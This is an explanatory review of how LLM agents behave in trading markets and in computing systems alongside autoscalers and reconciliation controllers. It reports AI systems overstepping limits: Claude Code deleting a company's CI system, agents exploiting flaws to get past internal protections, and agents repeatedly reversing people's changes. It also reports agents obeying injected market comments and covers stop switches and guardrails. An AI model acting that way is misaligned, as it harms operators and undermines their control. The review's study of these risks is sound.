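As more traders join, the first term approaches zero and the second remains. The reported values are 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the second term, so $\rho$ is about 0.48. Even an unlimited number of such traders would have about as much variance as two independent ones.

More capable models were more correlated, while whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this is right, buying models from several companies would help less than one might hope. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they aren't independent observations. The remainder also includes reactions to price trends and analysts' views, and two good traders could sensibly react alike.

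Other evidence also suggests that models respond alike. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' measures of market sentiment. The same work found that models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did. Traders who acted on such forecasts would buy after prices rose and sell after they fell, which is positive feedback.

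Whether correlation does harm depends on the information the models share. In the simulated market from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. When every trader except the market maker was an LLM agent with a roughly correct estimate of the value, the price was off by 1.3 to 2.1 on average, much less than with noise traders. Then every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The average error rose to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

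The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so this test partly measured whether they followed instructions. The market maker kept its spread at 0.5% throughout, so the simulation couldn't show buyers disappearing.

*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* isolates the effect of agents reading the same documents. Its agents saw the same market data and couldn't communicate, while the researchers varied the fraction of retrieved documents the agents had in common. This overlap caused herding, so agents that use the same news service could herd even if each had its own model.

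### Herding experiments

Strictly defined, herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a herding game that 32 finance professionals in London had played for an earlier study. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

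In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act in turn, and each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades, and the price adjusts after each one. The researchers asked what each trader would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader who buys on both or sells on both is in a cascade, because the signal no longer affects the choice.

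| | Language models | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed their own signal, basic game | 61% | 46% |
| Followed their own signal, when there might be no news | 97% | 51% |
| Cascades | 0–9% | About 20% |

The models herded less, but partly because they ignored useful information. After two purchases, the price in the basic game is

$$100 \times \frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84.5$$

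A trader who then gets a good signal should value the asset at about 92.7 and buy, but a model that ignores the earlier purchases values it at 70 and sells. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, the models calculated the value from the private signal alone. All of the models' cascades in the basic game went against the market for this reason. Such trades would dampen a bubble, but they also lose money.

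Firms would probably try to correct this. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was the best choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version with possible news, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes from these results that an agent's instructions determine how much it herds. That conclusion may be too strong, because the models still passed up many chances to herd when told that herding was the best choice.

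Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time when the labels used red for good news and green for bad, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. These models are old, and newer ones may handle both the labels and the trading history better.

The game doesn't test the crash described above, in which agents sell together without copying anyone. Its traders get independent signals, so the chance that all eight are misled is $0.3^8$, or less than 0.01%. If all eight read the same report and it is right 70% of the time, the chance is 30%. Trusting one's own information steadies a market when signals are independent, but it leads all eight traders to make the same mistake when they share a report that is wrong. Models may also give other people's opinions more weight when those opinions are presented as text. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study, Fin-Bias, in which models copied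 analyst ratings from their prompts.

### Whether varied agents would steady markets

LLM traders could make markets steadier if they replaced people who chase trends or trade at random. They brought prices closer to the asset's value when their information was good, produced few bubbles when that value was known, and rarely copied one another in the herding game. Different prompts could also make them act differently.

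*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested varied prompts by dividing the agents among five types: a long-term saver, a trend follower, a value investor, a cautious retiree and a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake report caused a crash in 4% of runs, down from about 92%, because the savers and value investors held their shares. With 400 agents, it still caused a crash in every run.

Varied prompts made Luna agents more likely to worsen a price fall that they had not started. Under the standard prompt, the agents did not react to price changes, but the varied prompts made some of them trend followers, which sold when the price fell. With 400 agents, the ordinary sell program then caused a crash in every run, compared with none under the standard prompt. Varying the prompts therefore helps only if it adds traders that will hold or buy when the price falls.

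Hansen and Lee also tried different profiles, including a typical human, a professional trader and a robo-advisor, but these hardly changed the results. The five types may have had more effect because they came with trading strategies, whereas Hansen and Lee's profiles mostly described who the trader was.

The evidence suggests that LLM traders are more likely to destabilize a market when a false report reaches many of them at once, and more likely to steady it during ordinary trading with good information. The same agents could do both, in which case their average behavior over a calm year would be a poor guide to how they would behave on the worst day.

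### Warnings from regulators

The Bank of England has said the most about LLM agents in markets. In April 2026 it told Parliament that it was using simulations to test AI risks and would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026, as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to study herding by agents. They are also considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*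 (2026).

In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, added collusion between agents and a loss of liquidity to the list of risks (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The growing use of AI in trading and payments has been observed, but the amplified selloffs are scenarios of what agents could do.

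The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, raised a related concern in 2024. Hansen and Lee summarize it as the possibility that widespread AI use makes firms' models more alike and markets more correlated. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* also lists the International Monetary Fund among the bodies that had warned of herding or concentration by 2024. Both warnings predate most of the simulations above.

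In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the questions covered herding and correlated decisions by AI agents at registered brokerages.

### Trading with real money

LLM agents already trade real money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* names RockAlpha and Composer as services whose agents manage real capital, and cites more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood had reported by September 2026. The 1,500 agents in the deeper simulated market would be about 1% of that number. But the number of accounts doesn't show how much money they hold, how often they trade, or how many use the same model or own the same stock.

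Some of these agents are probably slow. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took over four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration, while high-frequency traders act in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An agent that makes a single call to a small model would be much faster. The published code for TradingAgents only produces decisions, so a user has to connect it to a broker before it can trade.

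Models can also influence trading by advising investors rather than placing orders themselves. In a 2026 survey cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, 62% of investors reported using AI tools for investment decisions. Investors who receive the same advice could also sell together, though probably over a longer period, since each has to read the advice and decide whether to follow it.

It's still unclear whether LLM agents have disrupted a real market. The hoaxes that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* replayed moved real prices, but the paper doesn't attribute those moves to LLM agents, and the Emulex case happened long before LLM agents existed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes the balance between herding and independent trading in live markets as untested. It found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, so a small disruption could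 easily go unnoticed.

Brokers could investigate whether LLM agents caused a sudden fall in a stock's price, since they know which accounts let an agent place orders. They could check whether those accounts sold earlier and in larger amounts than other accounts that held the stock. They would also need to know which model each agent used and what it had read, because people and conventional algorithms react to the same news. The agents' sales would also have to be large enough, compared with all other selling, to explain the fall.

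## Dividing control between agents and existing automation

In a computing system, operators can decide which settings an LLM agent may change and which stay with existing controllers. That decision largely determines whether the agent and the controllers undo each other's work. LLM traders, by contrast, share a market with other algorithms but don't manage them.

### Three arrangements

The earlier service has 15 replicas and an autoscaler that targets 60% utilization. Suppose it responds too slowly and 20 replicas would fix this.

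If the agent directly sets the number of replicas to 20, the autoscaler soon returns it to 15, as in the earlier example. The agent can keep the extra replicas only by switching the autoscaler off, and then it has to adjust the number itself whenever demand changes.

If the agent may change only the autoscaler's setpoint, it lowers the target from 60% to 45%. The autoscaler then goes from 15 replicas to 15 × 60/45 = 20 and stays there. If demand grows by a fifth, the autoscaler goes to 24 replicas without the agent, and if the agent crashes, it continues with the last target. But a bad setpoint keeps doing damage after the agent has finished. For example, a target of 5% would make the autoscaler request 180 replicas.

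The third arrangement puts the model inside a fixed loop called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyze, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge. Ordinary code monitors the system and sends the readings to the model, which analyzes them and plans a change. Code then checks the plan and executes it. The model can't choose when to look at the system or how many times to act between readings. Its plan may change either the replica count or the target, so operators can combine the fixed loop with either of the other arrangements.

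*ARBITER* (2026), a design for repairing Kubernetes services, also gives the agent no direct control over the cluster. The agent uses evidence about a fault to choose one of a finite set of actions, but only deterministic validators and bounded controllers have permission to make changes.

### A language model in a fixed loop

*Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a 2026 study from Karlsruhe by Kara, Mate and colleagues, compared the fixed loop with an autonomous agent on two simulated systems. One was a wireless sensor network that had to balance energy use against packet loss. The other was a network with spreading malware, where cutting links contained the malware but reduced connectivity.

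In the fixed loop, the model had to decide at each step whether to change anything and, if so, what. The autonomous agent chose among tools for reading the status, metrics and history, making a change, and skipping a step. Both arrangements used the small models Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B, and the fixed loop also used Gemma 3 12B. In both, code rejected changes that would break the system's rules. The team ran each configuration ten times.

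| | Fixed loop | Autonomous agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time per step, all models | 1–9 s | 11–45 s |
| Qwen's changes rejected, sensor network | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen's changes rejected, malware | 43.5% | 90.0% |
| Ministral's changes rejected, sensor network | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| Ministral's changes rejected, malware | 61.8% | 86.3% |

On the sensor network, the autonomous Qwen agent lost 6.5% of packets, compared with 11.4% for expert-written rules, but used 12% more energy. Making no changes also gave very low packet loss but used a lot of energy. In the malware test, both autonomous agents kept about 90% of the nodes healthy, compared with 81% for the expert rules, but left the network less connected. The agents mostly struck a different balance between the two goals in each test than the expert rules did.

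Rejection rates in the malware test were high mainly because the models tried to cut links whose loss would have isolated or nearly isolated a node. Kara and colleagues suggest that the autonomous agent lost track of the limits as its context filled with readings and tool results, whereas the fixed loop gives the model a fresh prompt at every step. That would explain Qwen's results, but on the sensor network Ministral had fewer changes rejected as an agent than in the fixed loop.

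The experiment is weak evidence about oscillation because the simulation paused until the agent acted or skipped its turn. Even an answer that took 45 seconds was therefore based on a current reading. Kara and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not capture stability. They recommend language models as a fallback where no expert-designed controller exists, since the expert rules took about 2 milliseconds per step and never proposed an invalid change.

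### An agent that adjusts the autoscaler

Lin, Wang and Shahrad (2026), in *FunPilot*, tested an agent that changes an autoscaler's settings and leaves the replica count alone. They used a serverless platform, which starts copies of a program on demand and can go down to zero when there is no traffic. Its autoscaler recalculates the number of copies every two seconds. FunPilot works as follows:

1. An alert fires because responses are too slow or processor use is below 20%.
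2. Code collects the relevant metrics and a history of recent alerts and changes, and puts them in the prompt.
3. A first model call proposes a change if the case looks simple and low-risk. Otherwise a second model role gathers more evidence, and a third approves, revises or rejects its plan.
4. Code rejects changes to settings that aren't on an approved list, as well as values outside a fixed range, and applies the rest.
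5. FunPilot waits three minutes after a change before it starts another diagnosis.

The settings include the autoscaler's target number of simultaneous requests per copy, each copy's processor limit, and the minimum number of copies. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Lin and colleagues ran each of ten workloads ten times, for 30 minutes each time.

On eight of the workloads, FunPilot cut the time that alerts were active by 70.9% and processor consumption by 38.3%, compared with its starting settings. Those were the most common settings on a real platform, so part of the gain may come from poor starting values. On at least one workload, some fixed settings did as well as FunPilot or better. FunPilot took an average of 6.04 seconds to go from an alert to new settings, and a diagnosis cost $0.0082.

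After 11.3% of FunPilot's 238 updates, the application spent more time in violation of its targets than before. In most of these cases, traffic had changed after the update. In about three cases, the agent added so much capacity to fix slow responses that the low-use alert fired next, which is the start of an oscillation. This was rare, but FunPilot ran fewer than three diagnoses per experiment on average, so a longer oscillation had little chance to develop.

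Lin and colleagues did not test the same agent without the three-minute wait or with direct control of the replica count, so it's unclear how much of the stability came from these restrictions. They also note that lowering the autoscaler's target can itself cause oscillation, so an agent can destabilize a controller without competing with it.

In one workload, an outside service added a 200-millisecond delay that made the latency target impossible to meet by changing settings. FunPilot referred the problem to a person after an average of 3.1 diagnoses. The published totals imply that it changed settings 31 times over the ten runs of this workload.

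### When a controller reverts the agent's repair

A reconciliation loop is a controller that repeatedly returns a system to its declared configuration. In GitOps, engineers keep that configuration in a Git repository, and a program such as Argo CD applies it to the cluster. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, the self-heal option also reverts changes made directly on the cluster, after five seconds by default.

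Suppose a program keeps crashing because the 512-megabyte memory limit set in the repository is no longer enough. An agent raises the limit to one gigabyte on the live cluster. Argo CD restores the 512-megabyte limit, the crashes return, and the agent raises the limit again. If the crashes take a minute to return and the agent takes another minute to act, the limit changes nearly 60 times an hour. Kubernetes normally replaces the program's running copies after each change, so these repeated changes could cause more disruption than the original crashes.

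A smaller correction wouldn't help, because Argo CD restores the declared value however small the difference is. Unless the agent checks the change history, it could also mistake a crash after its repair for evidence that one gigabyte was too little.

Self-heal is off by default, so the agent's change lasts until someone commits a new version of the configuration, perhaps days later and for an unrelated reason. The new version restores the old limit, and the fault returns.

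Conventional controllers already get into feedback loops with each other. Strimzi (2026), a project that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, describes one with Kyverno, a program that enforces policies. Kyverno added a note to objects that Strimzi managed. Strimzi removed the note because it was not part of its desired state, and Kyverno added it again at the next update.

No public incident report seems to describe an LLM repair agent and an automated controller undoing each other's work. The closest published cases lack either the agent, as with Strimzi, or the controller, as in *CoAgent* (2026). That paper describes two LLM agents making conflicting changes on Kubernetes. One replaces a faulty software image while the other sets up a trial release that still uses it.

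The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such loops don't happen. In his article for SiliconANGLE, Vaccaro expects outages of this kind to leave no error in any agent's log, because each action looks correct by itself. An operator would have to compare both programs' change histories to see the pattern. *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum* (2025) automates part of this check by marking a specification as conflicting when the system has to reapply it repeatedly. The same test would catch an agent whose repairs keep being undone.

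### One owner for each setting

The usual remedy is to give each setting a single owner. For the service above, the autoscaler could set the number of replicas, the agent could set the autoscaler's target within fixed limits, and the Git repository could define everything else. To change the memory limit, the agent would then have to edit the repository.

Kubernetes can record which program owns each field of an object. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, a program sends its name and only the fields it manages, and Kubernetes stores the name with those fields. If another program tries to apply a different value, Kubernetes rejects the request and identifies the current owner. The second program can then drop the field from its request, accept the existing value and become a joint owner, or force the change and take over ownership.

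This check is more like a warning than a lock, because any program with write access can force a change, and an ordinary update skips the check entirely. Kubernetes recommends that controllers always force changes to the objects they own, because they may be unable to resolve a conflict. Strimzi first tries without force, and if there is a conflict, it logs a warning and overwrites the other value. It no longer conflicts with Kyverno over notes, because it now leaves alone the fields it doesn't own. But if an agent forces a change to a field that Strimzi does own, the two can still overwrite each other indefinitely.

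An LLM agent is better able to yield than a controller because it can read the rejection message and look for the owner's configuration. A guardrail should still prevent it from forcing changes or using ordinary updates. Kubernetes stores the owner's name but not the reason for the change, and Vaccaro points out that an agent can't tell whether another agent's action was a decision or a mistake.

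Transferring control of a setting also carries risk. Suppose a configuration file sets 15 replicas and an engineer deletes that line so that the autoscaler can take over. If the autoscaler hasn't yet written its own value, Kubernetes resets the service to the default of one replica. The Kubernetes documentation recommends keeping the line until a conflict shows that the autoscaler has claimed the field, or assigning the field to a temporary owner first. An agent that tidies up configuration files could easily miss this step.

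HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes how the company moved from giving an agent direct access to its production cluster to having a single program apply changes. An engineer had given that access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which deleted the system that tests the company's code. Agents now propose changes to the repository, a person approves them, and a reconciliation program called Flux applies them. In the first case, an agent responded to a disk over 91% full by proposing to enlarge it from 8 to 20 gigabytes, which worked without downtime. HelixML sells the agent product it used, and one successful repair is little evidence of reliability.

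Making changes through a Git repository adds delay because a person has to review each change, and Argo CD then checks the repository every two to three minutes by default. HelixML concedes that this is too slow for a disk that will be full in 20 minutes. An agent that checks the result too early may also propose a second, larger change before the first takes effect.

Some tools avoid the delay by changing the live cluster. Others let the model write the configuration file, which *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) finds unreliable. In the paper's design, the model only names the fields to change, and ordinary code edits the file.

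Giving each setting a single owner doesn't prevent every conflict. In the earlier example, the horizontal and vertical autoscalers each controlled a different setting, but together they kept adding replicas even though demand hadn't risen.

### Waiting periods, limits and stop switches

Placing a slow agent above a fast controller is the best-tested of the other measures. FunPilot and the earlier 5G experiment in which a model chose settings for a traffic controller both used this design with a real language model. Both improved on fixed settings, but neither compared the design with an agent that controls the system directly.

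FunPilot also enforced its waiting period in code, as does Google's AI Operator, an LLM agent that responds to alerts in production. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how AI Operator waits for a set period after each repair and starts a new investigation only if the alert is still active. Neither source reports what happens without the wait. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang compared runs with and without their arbiter, but only with rule-based agents, and the arbiter's wait accounted for few of its rejections.

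The evidence for limits on actions has the same gap. Guardrails blocked many bad changes in the HAProxy, Karlsruhe and FunPilot experiments, but every run with a language model had them, so the experiments don't show what would have happened without them. These guardrails also check each change separately. If a guardrail lets an agent raise capacity by at most 20% per change, ten changes in a row can still multiply capacity by 6.2, so operators also need to limit the total increase.

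At Google, a separate program carries out AI Operator's repairs. It first simulates the repair, confirms that there is an open incident, and checks whether another action is in progress. If the risk looks high, it asks a person to approve the repair. A "Red Button" lets engineers pause all actions by agents, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no figures on how often engineers have used the button or how well it worked.

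The risk of stopping an agent depends on what it controls. If it only adjusts setpoints, the existing controllers keep running with the last values it set, which operators can reset. If it has switched off the autoscaler and sets the replica count itself, nothing will respond to changes in demand after it stops. The stop switch should therefore also re-enable any controllers the agent has disabled.

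### Simulation and formal checking

Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents and compares their proposed repairs with those of human experts. This shows whether an agent chooses the right first action, but not how it responds when a controller has partly reversed that action, because a recorded incident doesn't change in response to a new repair. A dry run has a similar limit if it predicts the effect of one action but leaves out what the autoscaler will do five minutes later.

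A simulation of the whole loop can include such reactions. The Karlsruhe experiment is one example that uses language models, but it has no second controller or realistic delays. The simulated cluster in *Licence to Scale* could be a starting point for a harder test.

A simulation covers only the sequences of events that occur while it runs, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly as controllers are added. Two controllers that each take five steps can interleave them in 252 ways, and three can do so in 756,756 ways. A fault may appear in only a few of these.

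*Kivi* (2024) models Kubernetes controllers and events as processes and searches every interleaving for behavior the administrator doesn't want, including oscillation. To keep this manageable, it uses a smaller version of the cluster. It found two previously unknown problems in the source code of Kubernetes controllers. The search covers only a simplified model of the cluster, so a mistake in that model could hide a real fault.

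No one seems to have used this method on a cluster with an LLM agent. There is no short, accurate description of what a language model will do, but an engineer could represent the agent as a process that may take any action its guardrails allow. If the checker then found no oscillation, the result would hold for every model behind the same guardrails. An agent that is free to raise and lower a setting would always fail this test, since it can oscillate on its own. The guardrails would need waiting periods and a limit on reversals, and running the check would at least show engineers which restrictions they need.

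### Two proposed resonance scenarios

Goujon's book on the AAM/5C model, a proposed architecture for company computer systems run by agents, describes two ways agents could amplify each other's actions. Both are thought experiments, and the book reports no empirical results.

In the first scenario, an agent mistakes a surge of visitors for an attack and blocks the traffic. Another agent sees less traffic and removes servers. The first agent then lifts the block, and the remaining servers receive the full traffic. In the second scenario, one agent requests more servers and another adds them. A security agent flags the new machines as intruders because they are unsigned, and they are isolated. The first agent keeps requesting more until a budget rule blocks the requests and processes stop.

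Goujon proposes hysteresis for both scenarios, meaning an agent may reverse its last decision only if the reversal improves the outcome by a minimum amount. This doesn't fit either scenario well. In the first, it could delay lifting the block, which would keep legitimate visitors out longer and give the other agent more time to remove servers. Restoring traffic in stages, as GitHub did in August, would be safer. In the second, the rule would never apply, because one agent keeps requesting servers, the other keeps flagging them, and neither reverses its own decision. Signing new servers before they join the network would remove the cause.

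Goujon also proposes that agents get the consent of the other agents concerned, but only for highly critical actions, and these actions are not highly critical. The first scenario is still a useful test case because a conventional autoscaler could replace the second agent. If the block were short, the Kubernetes autoscaler's five-minute look-back would prevent the loss of servers.

### Agents as first responders

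Companies are already putting agents on call. In one example from Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer asked why about 44 tests on a new service weren't running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. People disagree about how much such agents should be allowed to do by themselves.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first to every alert and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Agents now write most code, so people who investigate failures by hand have become the bottleneck. Companies also keep their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers. An agent doesn't need sleep, so it could investigate thousands of weak signals that people now ignore. Tane is building a company on this idea.

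More alerts also give the agent more chances to act on a false one. Suppose 5,000 checks run every five minutes, and one result in 10,000 is a false alarm. That makes 144 false alarms a day. If the agent responds to 5% of them by making a change, it makes about seven unnecessary changes a day, and controllers may react to each one.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies directly to Tane. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but eventually to meet one that is too complex for them, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. People will join late and have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did. Hochstein can "even imagine the humans fighting the agents" as the agents keep repeating failed repairs. Hochstein is forecasting and does not cite a case in which this has happened.

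The forecast is based on the argument that a controller must be complex to handle many different situations, but this complexity makes it harder for people to predict. Hochstein thinks better models will make controllers even harder to predict, and cites a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents used unknown software flaws to get past internal protections. But more capable models should also make fewer bad repairs, so incidents could become both rarer and harder to understand.

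Tane suggests starting with an agent that can only read data, and wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can act without approval, which Tane's design also allows for some repairs. They mainly disagree about whether an agent will recognize a problem it can't solve.

FunPilot handed the unfixable delay to a person, but only after about three useless changes, and Lin and colleagues name overconfidence as the main remaining failure. Google's figures mostly concern diagnosis. Suggesting a likely cause to engineers shortened incidents by 10%, and dashboards that gather evidence automatically shortened the incidents they covered by about 44%. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no success rate for its repairs. It acts alone only on minor incidents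 and needs approval for critical operations.

If people do come into conflict with an agent, it will resemble the conflict with Argo CD, except that the agent will be the one reversing changes. For example, an engineer lowers a limit to protect a database, but the agent detects failing requests and raises the limit again. A simple defense is to make the engineer the owner of any setting changed by hand during an incident, and have code reject the agent's changes to that setting until the engineer releases it.

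Operators could rehearse the handover from an agent to a person before letting the agent act alone. They would introduce a fault that none of the agent's tools can fix, count the changes it makes before it calls someone, and measure how long that person needs to take control.
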